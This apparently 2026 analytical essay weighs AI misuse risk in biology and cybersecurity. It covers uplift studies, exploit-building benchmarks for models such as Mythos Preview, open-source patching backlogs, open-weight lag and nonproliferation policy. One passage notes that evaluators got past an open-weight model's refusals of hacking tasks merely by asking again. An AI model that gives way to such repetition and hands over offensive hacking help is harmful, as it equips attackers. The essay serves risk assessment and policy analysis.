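If physical skill is a large part of the explanation, beginners should gain more from AI when they work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that they do. Access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one task, designing DNA fragments with code, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. But physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because on long written virology problems beginners scored 0.53 with language models and 0.58 without them, which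 isn't a meaningful difference.

A model that scores very well on tests therefore removes only one of several obstacles a novice faces. OpenAI still treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It describes this as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change its mind. The precaution seems reasonable given how uncertain the Active Site result is.

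One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of it. The post also warns that such trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world, where users have months to learn how to get the most out of a model and other developers can build tools around it. Four major new models came out during the trial, so a careful laboratory study will nearly always be about models that are no longer the best.

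### Studies of planning with 2026 models

Anthropic has tested much newer models with both experts and non-experts, but the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, five teams of three non-experts used the model to devise catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams said it gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least with acquiring and producing the biological agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. These results are roughly what the skeptics would predict, since they think information is least useful for acquisition and production.

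Another exercise had a more worrying result. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models, and asked each pair to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours to produce a plan that the graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

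Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, using five pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model's answers didn't cover, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

These samples are tiny. No pairs worked without AI, so the 72.5 days is the graders' guess. Also, the task was to protect crops, and a plan that graders rate highly may fail in a laboratory. But both rounds suggest that a competent biologist with a good model can plan work in an unfamiliar speciality nearly as well as somebody who has spent years in it.

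When biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, their median rating of its uplift was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model tended to be too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch these errors, while the others carried them into their plans. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations Anthropic mostly relied on to judge the risk, so the exact ratings deserve little weight.

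SecureBio's experts reached a similar conclusion about a different company's model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version without safeguards provided "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed a human because of its limited judgement. In earlier tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to withhold practical details but would discuss concepts and the general direction of research. Withholding those details probably protects fairly well against novices, who need them. An experienced biologist may be able to fill them in, and could benefit from advice about where a project is likely to get stuck.

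### The trained biologist

A beginner with a chatbot will probably fail for lack of tacit knowledge, but this argument is much less reassuring about someone who has worked in a laboratory for ten years. She already has the hands-on skills, and perhaps access to equipment through her job. She may lack knowledge from a neighbouring speciality, so the skeptics' claim that AI supplies mainly information is a reason to worry in her case.

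Skeptics have some decent replies. Hands-on skill is specialised, so someone who is excellent with one organism may be nearly a beginner with another, and very few biologists have ever had to produce a pathogen in quantity or release one. Peppin and colleagues quote scientists from the Soviet weapons programme on how complicated it was to create a new strain of bacteria, even with state support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. The few people who could already carry out an attack alone don't need AI, except perhaps to save time.

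AI could make the biggest difference for the people in between, who can do most of the work but not all of it. Suppose that 30,000 people could carry out a serious biological attack today, and that one in 100,000 of them would ever try. We should then expect 0.3 attempts. If AI enables another 30,000 biologists in neighbouring fields to do the same, and they are equally unlikely to try, we should expect 0.6. (Only the number of people who could attack today comes from a source, and even that is a rough estimate.) The risk would double, but a trial of beginners would show no effect because they would be no more dangerous than before.

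The risk in this example also depends heavily on motive. If only one biologist in 10 million would ever attempt an attack, doubling the number of capable people would still leave the risk very low, though not zero. The US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Researchers have tested the tacit-knowledge argument mainly on the people to whom it applies best. The METR post calls for pilot studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. It says these would be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the experiments themselves could be dangerous. Until someone runs these studies, the case that AI helps experts will rest on planning exercises and experts' opinions. I think that evidence is good enough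 to reject the claim that AI adds nothing for a trained biologist, but not to say how much it adds.

### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on proteins, DNA or RNA. Some predict the shape of a protein or the effects of a mutation, and others propose new sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. These tools are the clearest case of narrow capability without agency. They have no goals, but a powerful one could make a dangerous person more dangerous.

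Peppin and colleagues thought in 2024 that the danger was limited. Drug researchers had found AlphaFold's predicted structures less useful than ones measured in experiments. The models behind such tools learn patterns but incorporate very little physics or chemistry, so they can't account for conditions such as temperature or acidity. The data needed to improve them are expensive and scattered, and much of it is private. There were no known cases of anybody using the tools to cause harm. Peppin and colleagues also noted that using the tools well takes expertise, which suggested that the risks were "primarily limited to state actors or sophisticated users".

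The last point has the same weakness as the tacit-knowledge argument, since states and sophisticated users are the ones we should worry about most. It is also becoming less true, because language models can now operate many of these tools. SecureBio tests this with a protein-design project divided into nine tasks, some of which use AlphaFold 3 and ProteinMPNN. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on every task it was willing to attempt, though it refused the highest-level planning.

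In another test, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the papers that described them. On average, its versions achieved 82% of the original performance. If an agent can do that, keeping a dangerous tool private may offer little protection once its developer has published the method.

Language models are still fairly poor at designing biological sequences without such tools. When OpenAI had Astra design DNA sequences that would attach to particular proteins, its designs beat those of Ledidi, a simple and freely available tool, only 11% of the time. Astra also fell short of the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests meant to show whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat, though OpenAI admits that it is hard to know where to set those thresholds.

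Mythos 5.1 did much better on a different design task. It was given RNA sequences and measurements of how well each performed an unknown function, and had to work out the pattern and propose better sequences. Anthropic concluded that it matched the best of 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. So Astra's results don't show that language models are bad at biological design in general.

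All these tests took place on computers. OpenAI is retiring the DNA test because another AI model did the scoring, so a high score wouldn't have shown that the sequences worked in real cells. Somebody would still have to make each design and test it in a laboratory, which a beginner would be unable to do even with excellent software. A government weapons programme already has people who can do that work, and better design tools would make the programme more dangerous even if language models never improved again.

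## Whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more

A lack of materials and hands-on skill probably stops most would-be bioterrorists, but it gives much less protection against hackers, who do nearly all their work on a computer. AI can also help the people who defend software, since they work on computers too. The harm done by AI-assisted hackers therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

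### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Nearly every large program has flaws that nobody has noticed, and some would let an outsider take over the program or read its data. After somebody finds such a flaw, an attacker may build an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to do harm. The program's maintainers can write a patch, which corrects the faulty code, but everyone who runs the program is still vulnerable until they install it.

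| Step | What AI does for attackers | What AI does for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Makes it cheap to search any program for one usable flaw | Makes it cheap to search their own code, even before release |
| Building an attack | Replaces scarce experts | Shows which flaws are serious |
| Fixing the flaw | Helps them learn from the published patch where the flaw was | Drafts the patch, which a person should still check |
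| Installing the fix | Nothing, but they benefit from every delay | Fairly little, since the delays are mostly organisational |

Making software flaws easier to find doesn't necessarily help attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find a random half of them. On average, the attacker knows about 25 flaws that the defender has missed. If both use the same AI and find the same 50 flaws, the defender hasn't missed any that the attacker knows about. The defender can then make the attacker's discoveries useless, but only by writing patches and getting people to install them in time.

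The speed of building an attack matters even when defenders find the flaw first, because the patch helps attackers locate it. If people install the patch within 11 days and an attack takes 30 days to build, they are protected before the attack exists. If AI cuts the building time to one day, they are exposed for up to ten days. AI can therefore make people less safe by speeding up attacks, even if it finds no new flaws.

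### The bug-finder analogy

In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that we have been through something like this before:

1. Automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years.
2. Anybody could download these tools for free, including criminals.
3. They nevertheless became mainly defensive tools.
4. Therefore, AI that is even better at finding flaws may not require extraordinary measures, such as government restrictions on which models companies can release.

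The tools that Kapoor and Narayanan compare to AI include fuzzers, which feed a program enormous numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. Defenders came out ahead because people who wanted secure software paid for much of the work on these tools, and because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the internet's early years, and say that the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset".

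Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw the same comparison in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that people worried fuzzers would help attackers find more flaws, which they did, but that fuzzers are now a critical part of software security. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies are careless about releases. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the long run, but disagree about how bad the next few years will be and what governments should do about them.

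The weakest part of the analogy is that a fuzzer usually does only the first step, reporting that a program crashed. A skilled person may then need days or weeks to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. There were exceptions, such as a 2016 contest held by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which programs found, attacked and patched flaws without human help, but only in software written for the contest. Attackers who targeted ordinary software still needed experts, who were scarce.

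### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was much better than earlier models at this second step. When Anthropic asked its earlier model Opus 4.6 to build attacks from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. They hadn't trained it specifically to hack, and they think the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

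Users of the model also needed little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. That is a far larger gain for novices than anyone has measured in a biology laboratory, although the evidence is Anthropic's anecdotes about its own product, with no comparison group.

Mythos Preview also found flaws that the older tools had missed. One had been in the video-processing program FFmpeg for 16 years, even though people have fuzzed FFmpeg so thoroughly that there are research papers on how to do it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and doubt that anyone could easily use it in an attack, but its discovery suggests that two decades of fuzzing have still left flaws to find. Many criminal gangs could afford such searches, since several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000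 and a thousand on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours.

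In the first round of AISI tests, Claude Mythos couldn't complete a second simulation, which targeted the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. About a month later, a newer version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These simulations were easier than real attacks because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

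*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes results from two academic benchmarks, published in May, that measured more directly how well models can build attacks. In ExploitBench, each model received 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of them, and no other model with the same supporting software did so on any. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in many kinds of software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though the academics who built ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

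### Whether it was an incremental step

The day after the announcement, Marcus gave three reasons for thinking it overblown: the testers had turned off sandboxing protection, open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and the model was only "incrementally better" than its predecessors. Newport agreed, and pointed out that in 2024 researchers had got GPT-4 to exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws that were previously unknown. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain Newport called "solid incremental progress".

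| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark cited by Newport | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Average steps completed in the AI Security Institute's company network (of 32) | 16 | 22 |
| Working attacks on Firefox flaws (several hundred attempts) | 2 | 181 |
| Highest level of control in ExploitBench (of 41) | 0 | 21 |
| Successes in ExploitGym (of 898) | 15 | 157 |

Progress looks incremental in the first two rows but not in the last three. Both patterns can be accurate, because an attack usually needs many steps and fails if any one of them fails. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 66.6% of the time. It will complete 0.666^10 of its attacks, or 1.7%. At 83.1% per step, it will complete 15.7%, about nine times as many. (The benchmark scores aren't success rates per step, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.) A skeptic who looks at individual skills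 will therefore see steady progress even when the number of completed attacks jumps.

Marcus was right that the Firefox test left out an important protection. ExploitBench partly addresses his objection, since it included a sandbox and Mythos Preview got past it in more than half of the cases. But this sandbox was inside the browser's code engine, so getting past it gave the model control of something like one browser tab. An attacker would usually have to get past further defences to control the whole computer. Carlini and colleagues report one case in which the model did that too.

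The claim about open-weight models comes mainly from an experiment by the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis" when his team gave them the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. However, the team had handed the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints about what to look for, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Newport's post. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to the skeptics, makes the same objection. This matters because a flaw is much easier to find in a few dozen lines of code than in a million.

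Another problem is false alarms. According to a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, the small models recognised all 18 flawed samples but also reported flaws in 12 of 18 sound ones. If a program had 10,000 pieces of code and ten contained a flaw, a model with those error rates would flag all ten along with about 6,660 harmless ones. Fort answers that most of the value lies in the system around the model, which can choose targets and discard bad reports. He thinks many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. His experiment didn't test this, though it may well be true.

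Fort's result would also be a poor reason to worry less about attackers. If cheap models that anyone can download find nearly the same flaws as Mythos Preview, attackers are better equipped than Anthropic's announcement implied, even though what it announced was less special than it sounded.

In June, Schneier still called the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true." In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. His case is stronger on finding flaws than it would be on building attacks, where even the replications that The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes leave open the possibility that Mythos has an edge. The skeptics were right to wait for outside tests, but those tests have mostly supported Anthropic's claim about building attacks.

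In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic suggested, but added that it might "wreak havoc" even if it was unreliable at everything except coding and mathematics. He also thought that outsiders couldn't tell real concern from marketing, and that this was itself a reason for government oversight.

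### Whether defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them

Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Firefox result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's position because it shows a defender with deep access to its own code using AI to find and fix flaws.

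By October the total was much larger. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thought this was an undercount because it had survey data from only some partners. The figure doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners fixed.

The evidence is clearer for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, because Anthropic publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

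| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. Maintainers released about one patch for every six or seven new reports. Some had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time. The backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller than the table shows. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, and some of those will be mistaken. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing.

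Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and calls the numbers "damning". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the 217 figure in the trade press. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic. The 217 comes from a public ledger that seems out of date, and Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes. Most of the 37,966 findings are unchecked candidates that nobody has yet reported to a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them.

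Garrity also takes the many duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" is a flaw that Anthropic had already logged itself.

His best evidence is about the quality of the reports. In October, Anthropic started a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports about curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, curl's maintainers rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision. Security firms that checked other findings for Anthropic had judged 94% of them to be real. Some of the gap may come from different standards for what counts as a flaw worth fixing, but volunteers still spend time on every report they reject.

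Defenders do not yet fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, at least in open-source software. Companies that own their code are probably doing better. Business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers, according to the company. AI may help the volunteers too. Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. But people should still check AI-written patches, which can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News notes.

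Anthropic's tiered access is also meant to favour defenders. The Hacker News describes a test of it with 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Opus 5.5 and 46 for people approved for defensive work. Only people approved to carry out authorised attacks got the model's full ability, and it completed 34 of the tasks for them. At least on tasks like these, the safeguards therefore restrict many defenders almost as much as they restrict criminals.

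### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

In June, Anthropic researchers measured how fast AI can attack a software flaw after developers publish a fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). They gave 18 Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The typical patch in the study had been public for 19 days before it reached Firefox users in a new release, and Firefox is one of the easiest programs to keep up to date.

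They repeated the experiment with 21 Windows patches. Microsoft keeps its source code secret, so it should have the deeper access that Kapoor and Narayanan say defenders have. Mythos Preview still built eight full attacks at an average cost of about $2,000 each. When organisations manage Windows computers with one of Microsoft's faster updating services, the computers may not have to restart and finish installing a patch until day 11.

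In 2020, by contrast, the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken attackers a month or more. Deeper access still helps defenders find flaws before anyone else, but it protects them much less once a patch is public.

These results have limits. Xiao and colleagues tested only Firefox's code engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows attacks work only for someone who already has some access to the computer. A criminal would also have to choose victims, reach them and avoid detection. But if building the attack was the slowest step, making that step a hundred times faster matters even if the other steps take as long as before.

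This suggests that the balance differs between kinds of software. A browser whose maker searches its code with AI and updates it automatically will probably become safer. Industrial equipment and medical devices that owners can update only occasionally will probably become less safe, as will poorly defended institutions such as schools and small hospitals. An average over all software would hide these differences, which matter because attackers can choose the weakest targets.

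### Attacks that people have carried out with AI

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many attacks have used AI or how much damage they did. Victims usually can't tell which tools an attacker used, and each AI company can see only the misuse of its own models.

We can learn more from what companies have published about who the attackers are than about the damage they do. The suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic described in November 2025 targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Within a year, its method had spread to lone individuals, which is worrying because we would expect this if AI were replacing scarce expertise. But we can't tell from cases like these whether the total amount of hacking has risen.

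Garrity's count is more systematic, though it measures something else. Of 442 published flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used two. He thinks this undermines the "danger narrative". The count does suggest that criminals have little use for most of what AI finds, or at least haven't bothered with it, but attackers ignore most published flaws, whoever finds them. Anthropic had also told the maintainers about these flaws privately, so the number may be low partly because those warnings worked. His list wouldn't include a flaw that a criminal found with AI and kept secret. It also doesn't show whether the attackers who used the two flaws had help from AI.

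The evidence from 2026 therefore rules out the extreme prediction that hackers would cripple the world's important software within months of a model like Mythos. It is compatible with anything from a small to a fairly large increase in successful attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan's decision to start treating cyberoffence as an urgent risk seems reasonable given what we know.

### What a cyber catastrophe would look like

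Thresholds such as 100,000 deaths are hard to apply to hacking, because most attacks cause financial losses and don't directly kill anyone. US government agencies value preventing a death at a little over $10 million. By that rough standard, 100,000 deaths are about as bad as $1 trillion of damage.

The most expensive cyberattack so far is usually thought to be NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017 and that spread around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, or 1% of that threshold. WannaCry, a few weeks earlier, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but nobody has shown that it killed many people. No known attack that used AI has come close to doing as much harm as either.

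WannaCry and NotPetya both spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya more than three months after it. The worst damage so far has therefore depended on delays in the last step of defense, installing the fix, where AI helps defenders least. An attacker with a model like Mythos might be able to strike sooner after a patch, when many more computers would still be vulnerable.

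To do a hundred times as much damage as NotPetya, an attack would probably have to disable something people can't do without, such as electricity across a large region, and keep it disabled for weeks. After breaking in, the attacker would have to keep defeating engineers who were trying to restore the power, often by hand. In the AI Security Institute's industrial simulation, a model could sometimes break in when nobody was defending the system, but the simulation didn't include engineers trying to undo the attack.

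Most criminals have little reason to attempt a catastrophic attack because extortion and fraud are easier and pay better, though a government at war might attempt one. Among other attackers, AI is more likely to add to the damage through thousands of ordinary break-ins, none of which would be a catastrophe even if together they cost more than NotPetya.

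## Whether defences can be ready before attackers have the capability

Email filters, DNA-order screening and quick software patching protect people only where somebody has already put them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse therefore depends on society building enough of these defences before attackers get capabilities that would overwhelm the existing ones.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

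In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who call it "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Marchant and Stevens compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions against them, and holding people liable afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to know before deployment, and that liability works poorly when the cause of harm is uncertain. Resilience means acting early to limit later damage. If somebody steals a powerful model, for example, a resilient society is less likely to suffer harm, and suffers less if it does.

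Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor make four main objections, partly in the 2025 essay and partly in their later reply to Thompson:

1. AI has no physical bottleneck. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and a government can easily afford to train a leading model.
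2. Restrictions would erode constantly as algorithms improved and hardware got cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening them.
3. Nonproliferation creates single points of failure. One leak could defeat it, and if only a few companies sold AI, a flaw in one model would expose everyone who used it, much as worms spread through Windows in the 2000s.
4. It restricts people's freedom because of beliefs about AI that reasonable people can reject.

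The objection about bottlenecks is a little too strong, because companies still need a lot of advanced chips to train a leading model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, export controls leak, but Moonshot also thought the chips were worth breaking the rules for. The objection about leaks is a good reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but a much weaker reason not to use it alongside other defences.

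### The exchange with Thompson

Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about dangers. In May 2026 he summarised their point that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did in the United States. But he thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers didn't foresee. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

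Kapoor and Narayanan replied, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that Thompson hadn't said what he would restrict. They proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects rather than harm that has happened.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
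- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of such policies to say how far they would go, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or keep researchers from moving abroad.

The features used to distinguish nonproliferation from resilience don't separate them very well. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders, which is precautionary and burdens biologists who have done nothing wrong. Screening is still a good policy because the burden is small and the harm it could prevent is enormous. Some restrictions on AI models might be justified for the same reason.

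Precaution also matters more for engineered pandemics than for hacking. A government can often wait for evidence about hacking, since most attacks are survivable and defenders learn from each one. The first clear evidence of the danger from an engineered pandemic might be the pandemic itself. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't say what evidence would be enough.

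Their historical examples are mixed. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption was a favourable case for openness because it is mainly a defensive tool. Dynamite was a less favourable case because terrorists used it widely, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that Americans accepted more government surveillance as a result.

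### Attackers can adopt AI faster than hospitals can

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In their 2025 essay, they attribute this largely to safety, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation they might face.

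Attackers can skip all of this, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. A criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the software, train its staff and make sure that a security update won't interfere with a ventilator. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, attackers will often have AI well before the hospitals they attack. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, raises much the same worry that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

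Kapoor and Narayanan concede most of this. They say the transition won't be smooth by default and that poorly defended institutions, including small government agencies, will be at real risk. They consider Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos, important but insufficient.

Skeptics could reply that an institution at risk doesn't always have to adopt defences itself. A school gets better spam filters when its email provider improves them, and a browser company can update millions of computers with little effort from their owners. DNA screening mostly requires action from the companies that make DNA. Defences can spread quickly when a few suppliers control them, although no supplier can quickly replace a hospital's ageing scanners. But Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to keep control decentralised, partly because everyone who depends on the same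 supplier shares its weaknesses. Spreading defences across thousands of organisations is more robust, but it takes longer.

Some institutions may also adopt AI faster than they adopt defences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, says that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. That would be worse than adopting both AI and defences slowly, because operators would be giving attackers new ways in before closing the old ones.

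### How far open-weight models lag

Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest reply is that nonproliferation would give defenders very little extra time. They wrote in 2026 that publicly available AI was "at most a few months" behind the best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using an index of general ability. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It still led the open-weight models on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

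Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI also looked at general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of task a model can handle. The estimates most relevant to misuse are about hacking. The AI Security Institute reports results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an index that combines several hacking tests.

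| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | General | 2 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on release | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, models from April to June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

"A few months" is roughly right, though slightly low for hacking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, so the gap may be narrowing, but the October estimate doesn't show this. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores in their index come from only a few tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly worse than the strongest closed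 American models.

Once a model's weights are public, its safeguards hardly matter. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. Running a very large model at home is harder, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer's computer catch up with the frontier within a year.

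One dangerous ability has already spread in this way. In June, Anthropic researchers reported that Mythos Preview could turn Firefox patches into working attacks. By the end of October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues had used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). They worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

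### What a few months are worth

Whether a few months matter depends on how quickly defenders can use them. If a defender needs *D* months to prepare for a new capability, and attackers get it *L* months after defenders do, the defender is exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller. Here are some invented examples:

| Defender | Time needed | Exposed with a 6-month lag | Exposed with a 9-month lag |
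|---|---|---|---|
| Browser company | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| Large business | 8 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Hospital | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Owner of old factory equipment | 60 months | 54 months | 51 months |

A restriction that delayed attackers by three months would make no difference to the browser company and very little to the factory, but it would halve the hospital's exposure and eliminate the large business's. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that nonproliferation can't replace resilience, but a delay could still help a defender who is nearly ready.

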